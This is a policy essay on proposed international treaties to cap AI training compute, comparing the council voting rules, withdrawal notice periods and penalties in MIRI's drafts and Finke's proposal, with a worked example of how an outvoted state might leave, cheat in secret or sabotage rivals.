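No international body can refuse a government or company permission to train a larger AI model. The European Union comes closest. Its AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models that took more than 10^25 operations to train, but developers do not need EU approval to start training. Finke describes efforts toward an international agreement as being at a very early stage. The voting and exit rules that researchers have proposed therefore exist only in drafts.

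### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, have begun to talk about its risks, but neither has accepted a limit. During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026, they agreed to set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which differ mainly in what they call the dialogue. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Donald Trump's preferred term for AI, and Beijing calls it the AI Dialogue. Officials had already held a first AI dialogue during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

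*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The dialogue does not commit either country to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump spoke against global regulation of AI there, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not explain what they would be or when the two governments would negotiate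 them. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement that the leaders had also agreed that AI should not start a major military operation without a human involved. They are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

The incident channel also needs more work. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most that current relations allow. He said this before Trump mentioned guardrails, but that announcement gave no details, so it is only weak evidence against his view.

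### Refused permission, or outvoted when others get it

A future council could disappoint a state by refusing to let it scale up, or by letting other states scale up over its objection.

A state that is refused permission to scale up AI may be tempted to do the work in secret if it has the chips and expects to avoid detection. In the payoff model, the council's refusal raises G, the value of the forbidden work.

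By contrast, a state outvoted when others get permission objects because it fears what its rivals are about to build. The vote does not forbid it anything, and if the limit rises for everyone, it can scale up too. Hiding its own work would not protect it from its rivals. In the model, its value of membership, B, falls, which makes leaving more attractive relative to both complying and hiding. It could also stay and race up to the new limit, or sabotage its rivals' projects.

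Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect similar behavior if a state rushes to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, without authorization. They think other governments would probably sabotage the project, though those with their own chips might join the race instead if they were not sure they could stop it. An outvoted government might react the same way to an authorized project, since the vote would not make it less afraid.

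Most of the historical cases involve states that a regime had forbidden to do something. They are an imperfect match for a state outvoted on AI scale-up, because none of the governments with secret weapons programs had asked an international body for permission to build the weapon. Japan is a closer match, because it asked to resume commercial whaling and openly left the whaling treaty after losing the vote.

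There is much less evidence about how states react when they are outvoted and others get permission. India's defeat over the test ban is the closest case, because the treaty let the nuclear powers keep improving their weapons, but other causes of India's 1998 tests probably mattered more. Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor shows that a regime's approval may not reassure a frightened neighbor, though Israel had not lost a vote on the reactor.

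### Two drafts from MIRI and its authors

The earlier draft appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. This is a very low limit, since by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times that many operations.

Under Article III of this draft, a 15-member council would govern the agreement. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have guaranteed seats, and all the parties would elect the other ten. Each member would have one vote, and none would have a veto. The agency's staff would propose changes to the limit. If council members could not reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting would decide. Ten members would make a quorum, so six votes could be enough.

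A 24-hour deadline makes sense for lowering the limit after an alarming discovery, although the draft already lets the agency's head make urgent changes alone for 30 days. Raising the limit is rarely urgent, and a state outvoted on it within a day could reasonably complain that nobody had listened to it.

*Article IV* also lets the council authorize exceptions above the limit, such as for medical AI, but only by a two-thirds vote. It would therefore be easier to raise the limit for everyone than to make an exception for one project. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need advance notice to the agency, which can reject them if it does not get enough access to the data. If the agency does not reply within 30 days, the run may go ahead. But the agency can extend that period as often as it likes, so a state could wait indefinitely without anyone voting against it. The state could then only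 appeal to the agency's head or the council.

In November 2025 MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a later draft with the same limit but a very different council. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the council's only members at first would be the United States and China, and it might never admit anyone else. Its decisions would have to be unanimous. A technical body would update the limit, but either country could veto a change. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would also need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.

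Under a unanimity rule, neither of the two leading countries could be outvoted on scaling up, because each could veto the other's proposal. Other countries that joined would have no vote on the limit, so the two leaders could forbid them to scale up and then agree to scale up themselves.

The council would also approve challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. If these approvals must also be unanimous, either country could block an inspection of its own sites. Baruch had a similar fear in 1946 about a veto over punishment. The draft partly makes up for this by relying on each country's intelligence agencies as well as on shared inspections.

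A veto also favors whichever state wants AI to advance faster. As training becomes more efficient, the same 10^24 operations produce a more capable model each year. To hold AI at the same level, the council would have to keep lowering the limit, and either country could veto any reduction. A state that was denied a higher limit could therefore get part of what it wanted by waiting.

### Finke's five-year agreement

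Finke imagines a five-year agreement among the NATO countries and China. The members would accept the limit at once and set up an organization to work out the conditions for raising it. Those conditions would have to address catastrophic misuse, severe disruption to society and AI that escapes human control.

Finke adapts this sequence from the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, whose members agreed to study the problem before accepting binding limits. AI moves much faster than ozone depletion, so he puts the limits first and leaves only the conditions for later. This seems sensible, because experts do not yet agree on what would make further scaling safe, and they could learn from a few years under restrictions.

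The members would still have to accept the new organization's conditions. Finke expects some members to worry about AI more than others, and he does not want the conditions to be too strict or too lax. If the members could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it. An extension seems to need their consent, so a state that wanted to scale up could reject every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to end. Finke suggests that the consent of some members could be enough, but then a majority could again outvote the rest.

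| Draft | Who decides | If members disagree | Notice of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier MIRI authors' draft | Council of 15 | Majority vote after 24 hours | 12 months |
| Later MIRI draft | United States and China | Limit stays the same | 12 months |
| Finke's proposal | Members, on conditions a new body proposes | Two-year extension, or the agreement ends | 4 months |

Finke bases his four-month notice period on how quickly a rival could build a data center. He imagines a country outside the agreement getting enough chips to train a model at the limit and starting to build one. The fastest frontier data center so far took about four months to build. Members should be able to leave and resume their own work in about that time, or the outsider might overtake them.

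The notice period in the MIRI drafts has nearly the opposite purpose. Under *Article XV* of the earlier draft, a departing state must spend the 12 months helping the agency make sure that the state cannot train dangerous AI after it leaves. Finke's shorter period protects a state that leaves because it fears an outsider, while MIRI's longer one protects the remaining members from the state that leaves. Under MIRI's agreement, members are expected to hold most of the world's advanced chips, so there is more reason to worry about a departing state than about an outsider.

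Finke's four-month notice period is shorter than those in roughly 70 percent of 86 agreements that other researchers examined. Notice periods in arms treaties vary widely. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, required three months' notice, and its predecessor required six. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons requires 12 months, and a member at war cannot leave until the war ends.

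Finke would leave out the exit clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, but that treaty is a poor example because it let members leave, and Japan used the provision.

### Letting auditors decide

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which auditors would examine each large project, instead of a council voting on a general limit. A developer using more than a certain amount of computing would have to pass audits of its model, security and management. A network of AI safety institutes, the bodies several governments have created to test AI, could pause the project if the risks were unacceptable.

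A developer that failed a test could fix the problem and apply again. This is an advantage over a vote, which may depend on which governments are friends. But Scholefield and colleagues also report that small changes to a test's questions can significantly alter the results, and that the British institute says its tests cannot certify a system as safe. A refused state could dispute the result, and probably would if the testers came from a rival country.

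Some of the proposals they review would instead allow the largest training runs only in a joint international laboratory. States would then have no large projects of their own that needed permission. Finke warns that governments might have to cooperate more closely than ever before to create such a laboratory, and that the laboratory could become powerful compared with any single member.

### A refusal by a council of five

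Suppose five states sit on a council and the limit is 10^26 operations. A and B have the most advanced AI, while C, D and E have less. A asks the council to raise the limit to 10^27 for everyone and is outvoted. A has a million H100-equivalents in data centers that inspectors know about, enough to complete a run at the higher limit in about a month.

The table shows my estimates of how soon A could finish that run after the refusal, at the same chip speed as in the previous section. I assume the secret site would have 100,000 chips and take four months to build, although building in secret would probably take longer and a site that large would be hard to hide.

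| What A does | Time until it finishes the run |
|---|---|
| Breaks the agreement openly | 1 month |
| Leaves on 4 months' notice | 5 months |
| Leaves on 12 months' notice and keeps its chips | 13 months |
| Builds a secret site | About 14 months |
| Leaves on 12 months' notice and gives up its chips | 13 months, plus the time to replace them |

With four months' notice, state A would get its model much sooner by leaving the treaty than by building it in secret. With 12 months' notice, the two routes take about equally long, and if A also had to give up its chips, building in secret would be faster. A long notice period may therefore push a state toward secrecy unless inspections are good.

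A could also ignore the notice period and start training at once in its declared data centers. It would give up any claim to have left lawfully, but it would finish training before most other governments could respond. Baruch similarly worried that governments would seize the atomic plants on their soil. A notice period does little to delay a determined state unless someone else can switch off its chips.

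The voting rule also affects what A does next. Suppose the council decides by majority, and only C votes with A. A needs one more vote, so it will probably stay and bargain, perhaps by offering D access to the new model or asking for a smaller increase. If the notice period for leaving is short, A can also credibly threaten to leave. If it is long, the others have time to stop selling A chips, which weakens the threat, and A may consider scaling up in secret if the bargaining fails.

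Under unanimity, E alone could block the increase even if the other four wanted it. But its veto would be weakened by their ability to leave together and sign a new agreement with a higher limit, much as the test ban's supporters bypassed India. A would have little reason to run a secret program, because most of the council would agree with it. Four months' notice would let the group act quickly, while 12 months would give E more time to negotiate.

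Now suppose that only A and B have vetoes, and B blocks the increase. A will probably suspect that B is protecting its own position. If A leaves openly, B will have good reason to resume training too, so A gains less than a state whose rivals stay bound. Working in secret would keep B bound. The Soviet Union had the same reason to hide its biological program from the United States. A short notice period would let A and B begin an open race within months, while a long one would slow the race but make secrecy more tempting. If inspections are weak, giving A and B vetoes and requiring long notice is therefore probably the most dangerous combination.

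Either leader could refuse C permission to scale up, and C could not stop the two of them from raising the limit later. But if C depends on them for chips, it could not do much by leaving, so it would more likely comply or complain.

Suppose the majority approves A's request over B's objection. A needs a month to train its model, and B cannot leave for 12 months. B may decide that sabotage is its only way to act in time. The council could reduce this danger by delaying any increase until a state that opposed it has had time to leave. The delay would harm A less than an attack on its data centers would.

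### Making a lost vote easier to accept

A council could avoid refusing states by name if it set one limit for every member, as *Article IV* mostly does. A state that failed to get a higher limit would know that its rivals were held to the same one, and it could not complain, as India did about the NPT, that the rules permanently favored a few countries. The effects would still be unequal, because a state with better methods would get a more capable model from the same amount of computing. Exceptions could also lead the council to single out states again, for example if it approved one country's medical project and rejected another's. A single limit is still probably worth having, provided the council publishes its reasons for granting exceptions.

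A fixed date for reviewing the limit would also help, because a state that lost the vote could expect another chance. The later MIRI draft has a review every three years. Scholefield and colleagues mention proposals to review limits every year, or even every couple of months. Finke warns that if the limit expires on a set date, companies could prepare for it and interested parties would know when to lobby. A deadline may also have hurried India into testing in 1998.

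An annual review, with the limit continuing by default, would avoid much of this. Three years is a long time given how quickly training becomes more efficient. But frequent reviews would be harder on cautious states, which would have to keep winning the same argument.

Members could also share the benefits of AI. MIRI proposes letting them use the coalition's monitored computers for approved purposes and helping poorer countries pay for monitoring. This could work better than the NPT's promise of nuclear technology, because the coalition can cut off a departing member's remote access to computers at once, while a country that leaves the NPT may keep a reactor it received. Sharing could also reassure a state that opposed a scale-up, if it got to use and test the new model.

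The offer would matter least to the states that other members most need to restrain. A country with a million chips does not need anyone else's, and benefits do little to deter secret cheating. The United States is also currently restricting access to chips rather than sharing it. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it tightened its controls on advanced chips for China, including chips that Chinese organizations rent in data centers abroad, AsiaOne reported. Shared access looks more useful for persuading smaller countries to join than for keeping the two leaders in.

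### Making exit less dangerous

Inspections should continue through the notice period. Otherwise a state could announce its departure, send the inspectors home and prepare a large training run while still a member. *Article XV* requires a departing state to cooperate throughout, but North Korea had a similar duty in 1993 and refused to let inspectors in. The rule can't physically force a state to admit inspectors, but a refusal during the notice period would give other members an early warning, and the rule would burden honest states very little. The rule would be much stronger if chips needed regular permission from other members to keep running. Finke notes that some researchers have proposed this, but he does not assume governments will manage to build it.

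It is harder to judge whether a departing state should give up equipment. The European Union's 2005 proposal for the NPT covered only what a state had obtained as a member. The earlier draft by MIRI authors goes much further, requiring a departing state to hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, including any it owned before joining. This would stop a state from using its membership to prepare for a race.

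But the United States and China would be unlikely to promise to give up their chip industries, and nobody could easily make them keep that promise. In the example, the same rule also makes a secret program faster than leaving the treaty. A narrower rule, covering only what other members supplied, would be easier to accept, and easier to enforce where a supplier could switch off the chips remotely, but it would do little about a country that makes its own chips.

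The last remedy is to agree in advance on what happens to a state that cheats or leaves to build forbidden AI. Negotiators may hope that a state will behave better if it knows the penalties. Baruch wanted fixed penalties for the same reason. Article XII of the later MIRI draft lists trade restrictions, visa bans and appeals to the Security Council. If these failed, or in an emergency, members could make targeted cyber or military attacks. In the earlier draft, these measures would still apply after a state had left.

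Such a rule would remove much of the benefit of leaving. But if other members might bomb a state for doing the forbidden work openly, that state has more reason to do it in secret. The legal argument is also weak. MIRI cites the UN Charter's rules on force as a precedent, but under those rules the Security Council authorizes the use of force, and the United States and China can each veto it. A treaty between those two countries could not by itself give them the right to attack a country that had never joined.

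MIRI offers North Korea and Iran as good examples of how other countries can respond to a state seeking dangerous technology, but the results are not very encouraging. North Korea kept its bomb despite sanctions, and inspectors lost track of Iran's most enriched uranium after the air strikes. Agreed penalties would be more believable if they started with steps that members could take quickly and reverse, such as stopping chip sales and remote access. These steps might restrain a small country. If the United States or China left the agreement, the most believable response would probably be for the other to resume training.
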